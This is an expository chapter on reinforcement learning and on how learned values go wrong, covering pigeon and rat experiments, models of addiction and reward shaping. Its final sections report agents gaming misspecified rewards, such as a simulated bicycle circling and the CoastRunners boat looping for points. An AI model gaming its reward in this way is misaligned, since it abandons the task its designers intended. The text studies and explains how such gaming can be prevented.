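Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) added an automatic response of this kind to a reinforcement learning model in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*. Their simulated pigeon learns three averages for the lit key: the reward per trial, v; the reward when it withholds a peck, q(withhold); and the reward when it pecks, q(peck). After each trial, v and the q of the action taken each move a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward the pigeon got. With food worth 1, q(withhold) approaches 1 and q(peck) approaches 0.

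The learned advantage of an action is its q minus v. Dayan and colleagues add to the advantage of pecking an automatic push equal to v, so the better the key predicts food, the stronger the urge to peck it. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much control the automatic push has, and the learned advantages get the remaining 1 − ω. The probability of withholding a peck is then

P(withhold) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = μ[(1 − ω)(q(withhold) − q(peck)) − ωv]

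and μ (mu) sets how consistently the pigeon takes the action with the stronger total. In their simulations μ was 5. With ω at 0.2 the pigeon learned to withhold on nearly every trial, but with ω at 0.8 it withheld on only about 40 per cent.

The long-run result follows from the formula. Food comes on exactly those trials when the pigeon withholds, so once behaviour has settled, v equals P(withhold). Putting in 1 and 0 for the two q values gives x = μ(1 − ω − ωv), and solving for v with μ at 5 gives these results:

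| Weight of the automatic response (ω) | Trials on which the pigeon gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

Even at the highest weight, the pigeon still gets some food. When it pecks, it misses food, which lowers v and weakens the urge to peck. It then pecks less often and gets more food, which raises v and strengthens the urge again.

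At this point all three of the pigeon's predictions are correct: the key leads to food on 38 per cent of trials when ω is 0.8, pecking brings nothing, and withholding the peck brings food. The prediction errors average zero, so more experience would change nothing. The pigeon loses food because it has a fixed response to a correct value, unlike the cart in the empty corridor, which had a false value that reward failed to correct.

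The formula also suggests why hunger did not correct the behaviour of the Brelands' pigs. If hunger doubles the worth of food, it doubles both the learned advantage and the automatic push, which has the same effect as doubling μ. At an ω of 0.8, this lowers the share of trials with food from 38 to about 34 per cent, but at an ω of 0.5 it would raise the share from 69 to about 76 per cent. Hunger should therefore make the problem worse only in animals whose automatic push already outweighs the learned advantage.

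### The maze simulation

A pigeon at a key has only two options, so Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze of 8 by 12 squares to see what an automatic response would do over many moves. Food lay just inside an n-shaped fence, and a light that the agent associated with food was elsewhere in the maze. The learned policy led the agent to the food by nearly the shortest route, while the automatic response led it to the light.

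The agent reached the food from almost anywhere when ω was small, but turned round and went to the light when ω was large. At values in between, the result depended on where the agent started. Dayan and colleagues mapped the squares from which it would probably visit the light first and compared the edge of this region to the event horizon of a black hole. They expected the agent to set off for the food after reaching the light, so it would usually take a detour but still get the food.

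The simulation shows a possible effect of such a competition, but it doesn't establish that animals behave this way in mazes. The agent did no learning in the maze, the light was worth as much as the food, and the automatic policy could already guide the agent round the fence. An animal's approach response is probably cruder than that policy. Wolfgang Köhler observed that dogs released far enough from a fence would run round it to get food on the other side, but dogs released close to it ran straight towards the food and got stuck.

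An agent that approaches whatever is nearby can look impatient even if it values future rewards normally. Dayan and colleagues give the example of someone on the way to work who stops for a cream bun, or who takes a different route because it passes the bakery. Story and colleagues found that a cue often triggers the choices people regret, which is consistent with this account. However, approach behaviour cannot explain all hyperbolic discounting, because people also discount hyperbolically in purely intellectual tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

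Approaching whatever predicts food is usually a good rule and needs no practice, since food in the wild rarely disappears because an animal moves towards it. This may be why evolution has not removed the response, despite the damage it does. Dayan and colleagues therefore expect ω to be fairly high. They suggest that experience might lower ω where approach keeps failing, and that willpower could be a process of deliberately lowering it.

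They also propose a reason the Brelands' animals got worse with practice. In an earlier theory by Daw, Niv and Dayan, animals plan early in training, because planning makes better use of limited experience, and later rely on cached values, which take less computation. A raccoon that plans can foresee that rubbing the coins delays its food, but once it relies on cached values it no longer looks ahead to that outcome, so it is less able to hold back the automatic rubbing. Researchers could test this with brain lesions known to shift the balance between planning and habit.

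A later model by Lesaint and colleagues combines a planner with cached values for objects, such as the key and the food dish, rather than for whole situations. Whenever the simulated pigeon holds back and gets food, the value of the key rises, which makes a peck more likely on later trials. The model pecks persistently when the cached values have a high weight, like most of Williams and Williams's birds, and soon stops when they have a low weight, like those of Sanabria and colleagues. It also moves its pecks to the harmless key, because food always follows when it attends to that key.

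The conflicting results could therefore come from differences between birds. But Lesaint and colleagues set the parameters by hand to match the general pattern, so the simulation doesn't rule out that differences in procedure were responsible. Cached values also don't fully explain the model's behaviour, because Lesaint and colleagues assume that the key's value adds to the tendency to peck it but not to the tendency to hold back, which is again a built-in bias towards approach.

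### Rare signals that food is coming

Pigeons also give up food in a task where both options require pecking. Stagner and Zentall let them choose between two white keys. Pecking the left key produced a red light on 20 per cent of trials, and food always followed ten seconds later. On the other 80 per cent it produced a blue light and no food. Pecking the right key produced a green or a yellow light, and food followed either colour half the time. The right key gave two and a half times as much food, but the pigeons strongly preferred the left.

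Neither cached values nor automatic approach explains this preference for the left key. TD learning would correctly value the left key at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the right key at 0.5. An urge to approach each key in proportion to its value would also favour the right key.

Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, gave ten pigeons a choice between two options. The informative option led either to a coloured light and certain food or to darkness and no food. The uninformative option always led to the same light and gave food half the time. The researchers varied how often the informative option produced the light. The table shows the pigeons' choices at the end of each phase.

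| Chance of food, informative option | Chance of food, uninformative option | Choices of the informative option |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 80% |

In the last phase, the pigeons had 24 free choices per session. At these rates, they would have got about 4.8 portions of food, compared with 12 if they had always chosen the uninformative option. The birds had formed their preference when it did not reduce the food they got, which might have made it more persistent. However, Stagner and Zentall had found the same preference in pigeons for which the preferred option gave less food from the start.

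Pigeons may prefer the left key in Stagner and Zentall's task because good news reinforces the choice that led to it. After pecking that key, a pigeon should expect food with a probability of 0.2. The red light, which appears with probability 0.2, raises this to 1, a prediction error of 0.8. The blue light, which appears the rest of the time, lowers it to 0, an error of −0.2. The average error is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so if both errors count equally, the lights add nothing to the left key's value. But if the pigeon ignores bad news, each peck at the left key brings an average of 0.16 in extra reinforcement. The right key brings none, because its lights never change the probability of food.

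There is good evidence that a signal for no food has little effect on pigeons. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which the signal at first reduced the birds' responses to other cues, but this effect weakened with training. Changing how long the signal lasted made little difference to pigeons' choices. In the experiment with ten pigeons, replacing the signal with darkness did not weaken the preference.

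Smith and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, the stimulus value hypothesis, in which a pigeon compares how reliably the signals predict food and largely ignores how often they appear. In a second experiment, they raised the chance of food after the uninformative light from 50 to 75 per cent and then to 100 per cent. The preference for the other option fell only at 100 per cent, when food always followed either light.

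The two explanations predict different choices when one option gives food half the time and the other gives it every time. If only the signals' reliability matters, pigeons should be indifferent, because each option has a signal that guarantees food. If good news matters, the option with less food has an advantage, because pigeons learn nothing new from a light that always appears and always means food. Smith and Zentall ran this comparison and found that pigeons were indifferent. They attributed the mixed results of earlier versions to pigeons' habit of favouring one side when they have no other preference. Moving the options between sides from trial to trial removed that problem.

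A simple version of the good-news account is hard to reconcile with this result. Suppose a pigeon values an option by adding the chance of food to w times the average good news, which is p(1 − p) for an option with a chance p of certain food. To prefer 12.5 per cent to 50 per cent, the pigeon needs 0.125 + 0.109w to exceed 0.5, so w must be above 3.4. But then an option with a 50 per cent chance would score more than 0.5 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1.35, compared with 1 for certain food, so the pigeon should clearly prefer it even though it gives half as much food. A version in which w changes with the situation might fit both results but would be harder to test.

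On either account, the pigeons correctly predict that red means food and blue means none. But the many blue lights fail to lower the value of the key that leads to them.

### Working for a cue after the food is spoiled

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) reported in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* that rats pressed a lever for a cue that signalled sugar water, even after lithium chloride had made them averse to the sugar water. According to Rigoli, later work by Burke and colleagues supports the result.

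An automatic approach response cannot easily explain the lever pressing. The cue is off until the rat presses the lever, so there is nothing to approach, and the lever had never been followed by sugar water. The cue's appearance could be better than the rat expected, but only if the cue still has value after the sugar water has lost its own.

A cached value provides that. Suppose sugar water was worth 1, so the cue has a stored value of 1. The illness then lowers the sugar water's worth to −1 but leaves the cue's stored value at 1. If the rat expects nothing from the lever and γ is 0.9, a press that turns on the cue gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which strengthens pressing.

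An agent that plans from a model of the world instead stores the facts that the lever turns on the cue and that sugar water follows the cue. It calculates the value of pressing when it needs it. With sugar water worth −1, that value is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so the agent doesn't press the lever. It would press only if it had come to count the cue itself as a reward, as Rigoli proposes.

Other devaluation experiments are harder to explain by either mechanism alone. In one, Rescorla taught animals that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Animals relying only on cached values should have kept responding to both cues, and animals that only planned should have stopped responding to both.

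A similar experiment weakened the first cue instead of the outcome. Rats learned that one cue came before a shock and that a second cue came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue alone until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second cue. TD learning predicts this because it changes only the values of cues that are present. But *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook, cites an experiment by Rashotte and colleagues in which weakening the first cue also weakened the response to the second.

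Ordinary TD learning has difficulty explaining that result, but the result does not require planning. The textbook describes a version of TD learning that tracks its uncertainty and which values tend to be wrong together. When one cue starts as another ends, the model links their values, so lowering one also lowers the other. An experiment in which an absent cue loses value is therefore weaker evidence for planning than it first appears.

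### Salt-deprived rats

A 1989 experiment by Berridge and Schulkin is harder to reconcile with cached values. Dayan describes it in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave rats sugar water and salt water, adding a bitter flavour to one and a sour flavour to the other. They then made the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives and offered them the two flavours in plain water. The rats preferred the flavour that had come with salt and reacted to it as they would to something pleasant, although they had disliked the taste before. Because the test water contained no salt, the rats could not have learned the new value by drinking it.

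Robinson and Berridge found an even sharper reversal in rats that had learned to avoid a cue for salt. When the rats became short of salt, they approached the cue immediately.

Adding the lack of salt to a TD learner's state does not solve the problem. If each state has its own entry in a table, the entry for "salt cue, short of salt" is new and still has its starting value. If the states share weights, the new state probably starts with the old one's low value. Either way, the cue's value cannot rise until the learner has tasted salt while short of it. A planner can avoid this delay because it predicts that salt will follow the cue and evaluates salt according to its current need.

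However, planning works here only because the rat's innate reward system responds to salt according to need. The rats in Balleine's 1992 experiment seem to have lacked this kind of knowledge about food, since the full rats kept pressing the lever until they had tasted the food while full. A bodily need can immediately change the value of some things, but apparently not all.

A 1995 experiment by Balleine and colleagues found both patterns in the same animals. Hungry rats learned to perform one action and then a second to get a food pellet. The experimenters then fed half of the rats and tested all of them without pellets. The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry rats did, but they performed the second, which came just before the food, much less often. Full rats that had eaten some of the pellets while full before the test also performed the first action less often.

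Dayan's model explains these results by giving each cue two sources of value. One is a cached value, and the other comes from the outcome that the cue brings to mind, which an innate system evaluates according to the animal's present needs. The second source contributes more when the cue comes shortly before the outcome, so a change in need immediately affects cues close to the food but has little effect on earlier ones. This would explain why Rescorla's animals stopped responding to the light but not to the tone. The model can also account for the behavior of Parkinson's rats if the cue kept enough of its cached value to make pressing worthwhile.

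These experiments count against TD learning as a complete model of how brains assign value, but not against brains using it. Dayan keeps the TD error in his model and changes its inputs. He also noted that researchers had so far recorded dopamine neurons in only one motivational state at a time. In a single state the two sources of value agree, so a good match between dopamine and TD errors could not show whether the second source existed.

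### Planning as a remedy in machines

A program that plans can correct an outdated value much faster than one that relies on cached values. Suppose the cart's program has a map that includes what is at the end of the corridor. After one empty trip, it changes the entry for the large parcel from 10 to 0. On the next run, it calculates that turning into the corridor is worth nothing and picks up the small parcel instead. It has lost 1 point, compared with 10 when the cart used cached values and a learning rate of 0.2. If someone tells the program that the parcel is gone, it can avoid the empty trip too.

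Full planning usually takes too much computation, though. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves. A practical program therefore searches a few moves ahead and uses stored values for everything beyond. This removes the effect of a false stored value only if the search goes past the state that has it. If the cart looks only one move ahead from the junction, it uses the old stored value of 9 at the entrance to the corridor and computes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same wrong answer as before.

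The program also needs the value of an outcome under new conditions. If a programmer changes the reward function and the planner has direct access to it, the planner can use the new rewards immediately, much as the salt-deprived rats did. If the planner has to learn what outcomes are worth from the rewards it has received, its plans will be out of date until it has sampled the outcome again, as with the full rats at the lever.

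Even a perfect plan has no effect if something else controls the action. In the model by Lesaint and colleagues, the planner learns that pecking cancels the food and so favors holding back, but simulated pigeons that give cached values a high weight peck anyway. A program that blends a planner's output with a cached policy can fail in the same way, even without an innate tendency to approach. Improving the planner would not help unless its output also carried more weight.

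## Learning rules whose prediction errors do not cancel out

Under the ordinary TD rule, the prediction error shrinks to zero as a cue's value rises, so a reward stops raising that value once the agent fully expects it. If something kept the error positive however high the value became, more experience would make the prediction worse. Values would then grow without limit even in a table, which stores each state's value separately. In the earlier example of two states and one weight, the growth came from shared parameters.

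### A drug that adds to the error

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine levels, cocaine directly and nicotine and heroin indirectly. If dopamine carries the TD error, such a drug could produce a positive error whatever the animal expected. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on this idea. Apart from a detail of discounting, the error when the agent takes the drug is

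δ = max[r + γV(next) − V(current) + D, D]

where max means the larger of the two quantities. The drug has an ordinary reward, r, which the agent can learn to expect. D is the extra dopamine, which no prediction can offset.

Suppose r and D are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and each use ends the run. The first use gives an error of 2 and raises the value of the cue before the drug to 0.2. After seven uses the value is 1.04, slightly more than the drug's ordinary reward. From then on the error is always 1, so each use adds 0.1. The value is about 10 after 100 uses and 100 after 1,000.

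The value keeps rising only because the error has a floor. If D were just added to the ordinary error, the value would rise to 2 and stop, as it would for any reward of 2.

Redish's agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the value of the state it leads to. The table shows how often, without discounting, the agent would choose the drug over another reward whose value it has already learned.

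| Previous uses of the drug | Other reward of 1 | Other reward of 5 | Other reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 21% | 6% |
| 100 | 91% | 67% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 83% |

After 1,000 uses of the drug, an agent choosing between it and a reward of 20 averages about 4 points per choice. It would average about 19 if the drug's value had stayed at 1. Choosing the drug is therefore self-defeating, provided D counts as a disturbance of learning rather than as reward. An agent that foresaw the effect might refuse the first dose, as Byrnes refuses cigarettes, but this agent does not look ahead.

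In his own simulations, Redish used an r of 1 and a much smaller D of 0.025. The agents chose the drug less often when the other reward was larger, and more often as they gained experience. When he raised the cost of both rewards, drug use fell about half as steeply as use of the natural reward. Redish suggests that these results could explain why paying people to abstain from cocaine helps but does not always work. He expects such payments to work best early in the move from casual use to addiction.

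The economic theory of rational addiction holds that users maximise their discounted total and continue because the immediate discomfort of quitting outweighs its distant benefits. Redish's agent, by contrast, gets a smaller total than it could because the drug has distorted its values. According to Redish, only his model implies that users become less sensitive to price the more they have used the drug.

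### How far the value can rise

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in a brain. He tried a version in which each use of the drug reduced the effect of all rewards and drugs by 1 per cent, and the agents behaved much as before. In the example above, the drug's value would level off at about 10.3, which is still ten times its original reward.

For the value to grow without limit, the drug must also follow the cue nearly every time. When the drug fails to appear, the ordinary rule applies and removes a tenth of the stored value. If the drug follows the cue nine times in ten, the value levels off at about 9, where nine gains of 0.1 balance one loss of 0.9. With Redish's smaller D, the value would settle at about 0.92, close to the correct value of 0.9.

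The model explains relapse less well. If the drug disappears after 100 uses, the cue's value falls below 1 within 23 visits, and nothing in the rule would raise it again. Yet extinguished responses often return. Redish acknowledged that TD learning models extinction poorly even for natural rewards, and suggested that a better model might have to add new states.

### Tests with cocaine and nicotine

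Blocking can test the model because it depends on a fully expected reward producing no error. A fully expected drug should still produce an error of at least D, so a second cue added to a reliable one should gain value too. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine and other addictive drugs.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rodents that had learned to give themselves cocaine, and found blocking. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, reported evidence against a related prediction of Redish's rule, that even a smaller-than-expected dose raises the drug's value as long as its D is above zero. Their animals learned that the reward had become smaller.

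Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine may be a poor test. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine and can reduce the firing of dopamine neurons. Nicotine increases the short bursts of dopamine activity that researchers associate with prediction errors, so it might be more likely to prevent blocking.

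They tested this with 134 male rats. Over ten days, some of the rats learned that a light or tone came with food or an infusion of nicotine, while the others got the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, a second cue accompanied the reward in every group. The rats could then press a lever that produced only the second cue, or another lever that did nothing. A score of 0.5 meant the rats pressed both levers equally often.

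With food, rats that already had a reliable first cue scored 0.59 for the second cue, compared with 0.69 for the others, which is the usual blocking effect. With nicotine, the scores were 0.57 and 0.55, which Jaffe and colleagues interpreted as an absence of blocking. But neither nicotine group scored reliably above 0.5, so there may have been no learning to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

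The stronger claim concerns the seven rats that had worked hardest for the first nicotine cue. They scored 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not significant. The comparable food group's score dropped significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. With so few animals, a real drop could easily go undetected, so this is weak evidence that nicotine prevents blocking.

Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons provides better evidence that an artificial error can have the effect Redish described. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, review the experiments in which Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by stimulating these neurons with light. The stimulation worked when it coincided with an expected reward but not when it came between trials. Stimulating the neurons when an expected reward failed to appear made the rats'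 response die away more slowly. However, these experiments used light rather than a drug, and Keiflin and Janak noted that nobody had explicitly tested whether dopamine prediction errors have this causal role in addiction.

Redish also predicted that dopamine in experienced animals would rise at both the cue and the drug, whereas with a fully expected natural reward it rises only at the cue. He cited an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both rises in rats trained with cocaine. This result fits the model, but cocaine raises dopamine chemically anyway, so the rise at the drug does not show that the cue's value is still growing.

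D'Souza, Wongsa and Duvauchelle, in *Diazepam pretreatment prior to conditioning alters cue influences*, report that cocaine raised dopamine more after cues that predicted it only half the time than after reliable cues, which suggests that expectations affect the response to the drug. Redish's model is compatible with this result because predictions can offset r, though they cannot offset the extra component, D. With his r of 1 and D of 0.025, the drug would produce an error of about 0.51 after the uncertain cue and 0.025 after the reliable one. The experiment would count against the model only if D also disappeared.

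### Revisions of the model

The blocking results suggest that cocaine does not always produce an error that prediction cannot cancel. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) broadens Redish's earlier account. It treats addiction as the result of several vulnerabilities in how people and animals make decisions, so a failure of one mechanism need not explain every case.

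*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) instead changes how learned value affects behaviour. In this model, a cue's attraction depends on both what the animal has learned and the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. A change of state can therefore make a cue more attractive immediately, without a new prediction error, as salt deprivation did in the experiments described earlier. This could explain a sudden return of craving, which Redish's rule cannot explain.

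Other critics object to the whole approach. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) argues that models based on TD learning fit the view that addiction is a brain disorder and may poorly match how people experience addiction. A model can reproduce persistent choices in a simulation and still leave out much of what keeps a person using a drug.

### Addiction in a game of Snake

Artificial agents don't have dopamine for a drug to act on, but a programmer can still put something like a drug into their environment, as Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) did with the game Snake in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds, and each seed makes the snake longer. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself, so a longer snake is harder to steer.

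Their version had a grid of eight squares by eight and a snake that began four squares long. A seed gave 20 points and added one square. A second item, the "drug", gave more points but also made the snake grow much faster. The agents used ordinary Q-learning with a table and a γ of 0.9. Behzadan and colleagues compared three settings:

| Setting | Points for the drug | Squares added by the drug |
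|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 |

Behzadan and colleagues trained the agents 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 tests. Agents in the games with an active drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant. They also scored lower than agents in the game where the drug had no effect, and their scores levelled off while those of the other agents were still improving. The researchers concluded that addictive behaviour can arise in artificial agents.

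The drug in this experiment is a larger ordinary reward followed by delayed harm, and Q-learning can learn both. The experiment does not reproduce Redish's mechanism because it has no extra component D to keep the prediction error positive, so the values can settle. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that more exploration could free the agents from their poor strategies, which would make the problem closer to a learning trap than to Redish's model.

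It is also unclear whether eating the drug was a mistake. An agent likely to crash within a few moves should prefer 120 points now to 20, because the game will probably end before the extra length matters. The higher-scoring agents played a different game, in which the second item did not make the snake grow. A better comparison would be the highest score an agent could reach in the same game with the drug present.

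The mathematical definition has a similar problem. Behzadan and colleagues call a choice addictive if the state after the drug is worth less than the state the agent could otherwise have reached, but the drug's immediate reward more than makes up for the difference. If those values are correct, the drug is the better choice by the agent's own discounted return. Taking the drug could still lower the undiscounted score, but because γ is 0.9, not because a prediction is false.

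Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that would guarantee such choices, and said that the strong drug met it. However, for this grid and discount factor, their formula requires a drug worth more than 55 seeds, and the strong drug was worth only six. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so such choices could still occur without it, but the experiment does not confirm the formula.

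### Learning more from good surprises than bad ones

Positive errors can also have too much influence if the agent learns faster from them than from negative ones. Suppose a cue leads to +1 or −2 with equal chance, so its true value is −0.5. An agent with a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones will settle, on average, where

0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × (V + 2)

which gives V = 0.25. The average error there is −0.75, but learning has stopped because the smaller positive errors count three times as much. If the alternative is 0, the agent will keep choosing the cue and lose half a point each time on average. Unlike the value of Redish's drug, this false value is stable, and further experience will neither raise it much nor correct it.

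Biology gives reasons to expect some asymmetry. According to Liebenow and colleagues, dopamine neurons normally fire only about four times a second. They can fire much faster after a good surprise, but their firing can't drop below zero after a bad one, which leaves little room to signal how bad it was. Liebenow and colleagues also cite evidence that different genes affect learning from good and bad outcomes, and that some dopamine neurons become more active after punishment.

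Cocaine may add to the asymmetry. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes recordings from rats that had given themselves cocaine. Their dopamine neurons did not reduce their firing when an expected reward failed to appear. If a missing reward produced only a fifth of the normal error, then at a learning rate of 0.1 a value would take 35 trials to halve instead of seven. But the neurons also responded to unexpected rewards more weakly and with poorer timing, and brain imaging by Rutgers researchers found a weaker error signal in people addicted to cocaine. These findings suggest that cocaine impairs learning from errors in general, whereas in Redish's model the drug produces a persistent positive error.

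A learning rule can treat good and bad outcomes separately and still learn correct values. Liebenow and colleagues describe a model by Sands and Kishida that learns one value from rewards and another from punishments, each with its own TD error, and subtracts the second from the first. In the example, the reward value settles at 0.5 and the punishment value at 1, so the difference is −0.5, which is correct. Different learning rates change only how quickly the two values settle.

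The model also allows a different discount factor for each value, which can reverse the result. If the outcome comes ten steps after the cue, with a γ of 0.99 for rewards and 0.9 for punishments, the cue's net learned value is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ − 1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about +0.10. The agent therefore approaches the cue even though it leads to more punishment than reward, and both prediction errors still average zero.

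*Pathological Reinforcement in Sign-Gated Dual-Trace Temporal-Difference Learning* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a related effect in a learning rule that uses memory traces. A memory trace records a recent cue and fades with each step. When an error occurs, the cue's value changes in proportion to what remains of the trace. The rule has two traces, one for positive errors and one for negative errors, which fade at different rates.

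Suppose the outcome is again +1 or −2 with equal chance, ten steps after the cue. If the trace for good surprises keeps 0.9 of its strength at each step, 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, remains at the end. If the trace for bad surprises keeps 0.8, only 0.107 remains. Starting from a value of 0, the average change, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

0.5 × 1 × 0.349 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.107 = 0.067

The cue gains value although it loses the agent half a point on average. With these numbers, the good surprise outweighs the bad one, making the average change in value positive, only if the traces have faded for at least six steps. The preprint starts its traces slightly later, which reduces the average change from 0.067 to 0.047.

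This timing also determines whether the value keeps growing. In the preprint's version, the trace is still zero when the agent leaves the cue, so the negative error at that moment cannot lower the cue's value. The value therefore rises by the same average amount on every trial, without limit. In the usual version of TD learning, the trace begins with the cue, so that error lowers the value, which settles at about +0.06, still too high.

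The result is purely mathematical and applies to an idealised task in which the agent recognises nothing between the cue and the outcome. If the agent could learn values for the states in between, the last state before the outcome would acquire a negative value, because neither trace would have time to fade. TD learning could then pass that negative value back towards the cue.

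## Learned value used as if it were reward

In Redish's model, every dose of the drug adds an amount to the prediction error that no later error cancels. An ordinary conditioned reinforcer has no such lasting effect, because the agent gets a positive error when it unexpectedly reaches the cue and a negative error when it leaves the cue without a reward. This balance depends on how the learning rule uses value. If a programmer, or some process inside the agent, adds the cue's value to the reward itself, the agent can gain from the cue on every visit, even when all its predictions are correct.

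### Why a loop earns nothing under the TD rule

Suppose somebody puts the 10-point parcel back in the warehouse, so the cart's stored values of 9 for the corridor entrance and 10 for the far end are correct again. With γ at 0.9, driving from the entrance to the far end gives a TD error of 0, as before. Turning back without the parcel gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The cart has to turn back before it can reach the far end again, so the negative error teaches the actor not to drive back and forth.

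The same is true of any route. Over n moves from state s₀ to state sₙ, the parts of the TD errors that come from predictions add up, after discounting, to

[γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … = γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the route ends where it began, the total is −(1 − γⁿ)V(s₀). This is zero when γ is 1, and a small loss when γ is below 1 and the value is positive, so only primary reward can make a loop worthwhile.

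A programmer who wants the cart to learn faster might give it a bonus equal to the value of each place it reaches. From the corridor entrance, the cart can drive to the far end for a bonus of 10 and then pick up the parcel for 10 points, which ends the run with a discounted total of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. It can also shuttle between the far end and the entrance forever, collecting bonuses of 10 and 9 in turn. This gives a discounted total of (10 + 0.9 × 9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 95, so the best policy under the new reward is never to pick up the parcel.

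More experience would not help. The bonus is now part of the cart's primary reward, so the critic would correctly learn that shuttling is worth 95. The only failure is that the cart doesn't do what the programmer intended.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Programmers give such bonuses because, if the only reward comes after many correct moves, an agent that starts by moving at random may never find it. Adding rewards along the way to guide the agent is called reward shaping.

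Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The programmer first assigns each state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, which can be anything. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This has the same form as the predicted part of the TD error and cancels around loops in the same way. With this kind of shaping reward, the altered task has the same best policies as the original.

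Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title as the paper, sets out the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the highest discounted total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the average of r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

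This is the equation for the best totals in the altered task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the total for every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every run ends and that the end state has a potential of 0.

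If the programmer knows the true values of the best policy and uses them as potentials, the best achievable value in the altered task is 0 in every state. The agent no longer has to plan ahead, because it can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. The sum r + F then equals the TD error of a perfectly trained critic. The programmer can therefore safely use knowledge of which states are promising to reward changes in value, though the same knowledge misled the cart when it was used to give a bonus for each arrival.

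Shaping with an estimate of the values can also reduce learning time substantially, according to Ng and colleagues. In one of their experiments, each step on a grid gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction only about 80% of the time. The potential was based on a rough estimate of the remaining steps, the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag collected. The agent could not collect a flag again, so it could not earn the same increase twice.

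They also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, though it may be harmless in a particular one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

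### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm had already run into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius near its starting point. On each lap the program earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

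Klassen reduces the case to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the programmer adds 3 points for every move to the right, a step right and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. The remedy is to give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so that a step right still adds 3 but a step left subtracts 3. A step right and a step back then give 2 − 4 = −2, as they did before shaping. The shaping rewards from the first position to the last add up to 9, whatever route the bicycle takes.

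The best-known case comes from the video game CoastRunners, in which players are meant to finish a boat race but score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

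DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping reward that was not based on potentials. That describes the mathematics well, although the points came from the game's designers. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. If the boat had earned points for progress around the course and lost them for going back, it would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon.

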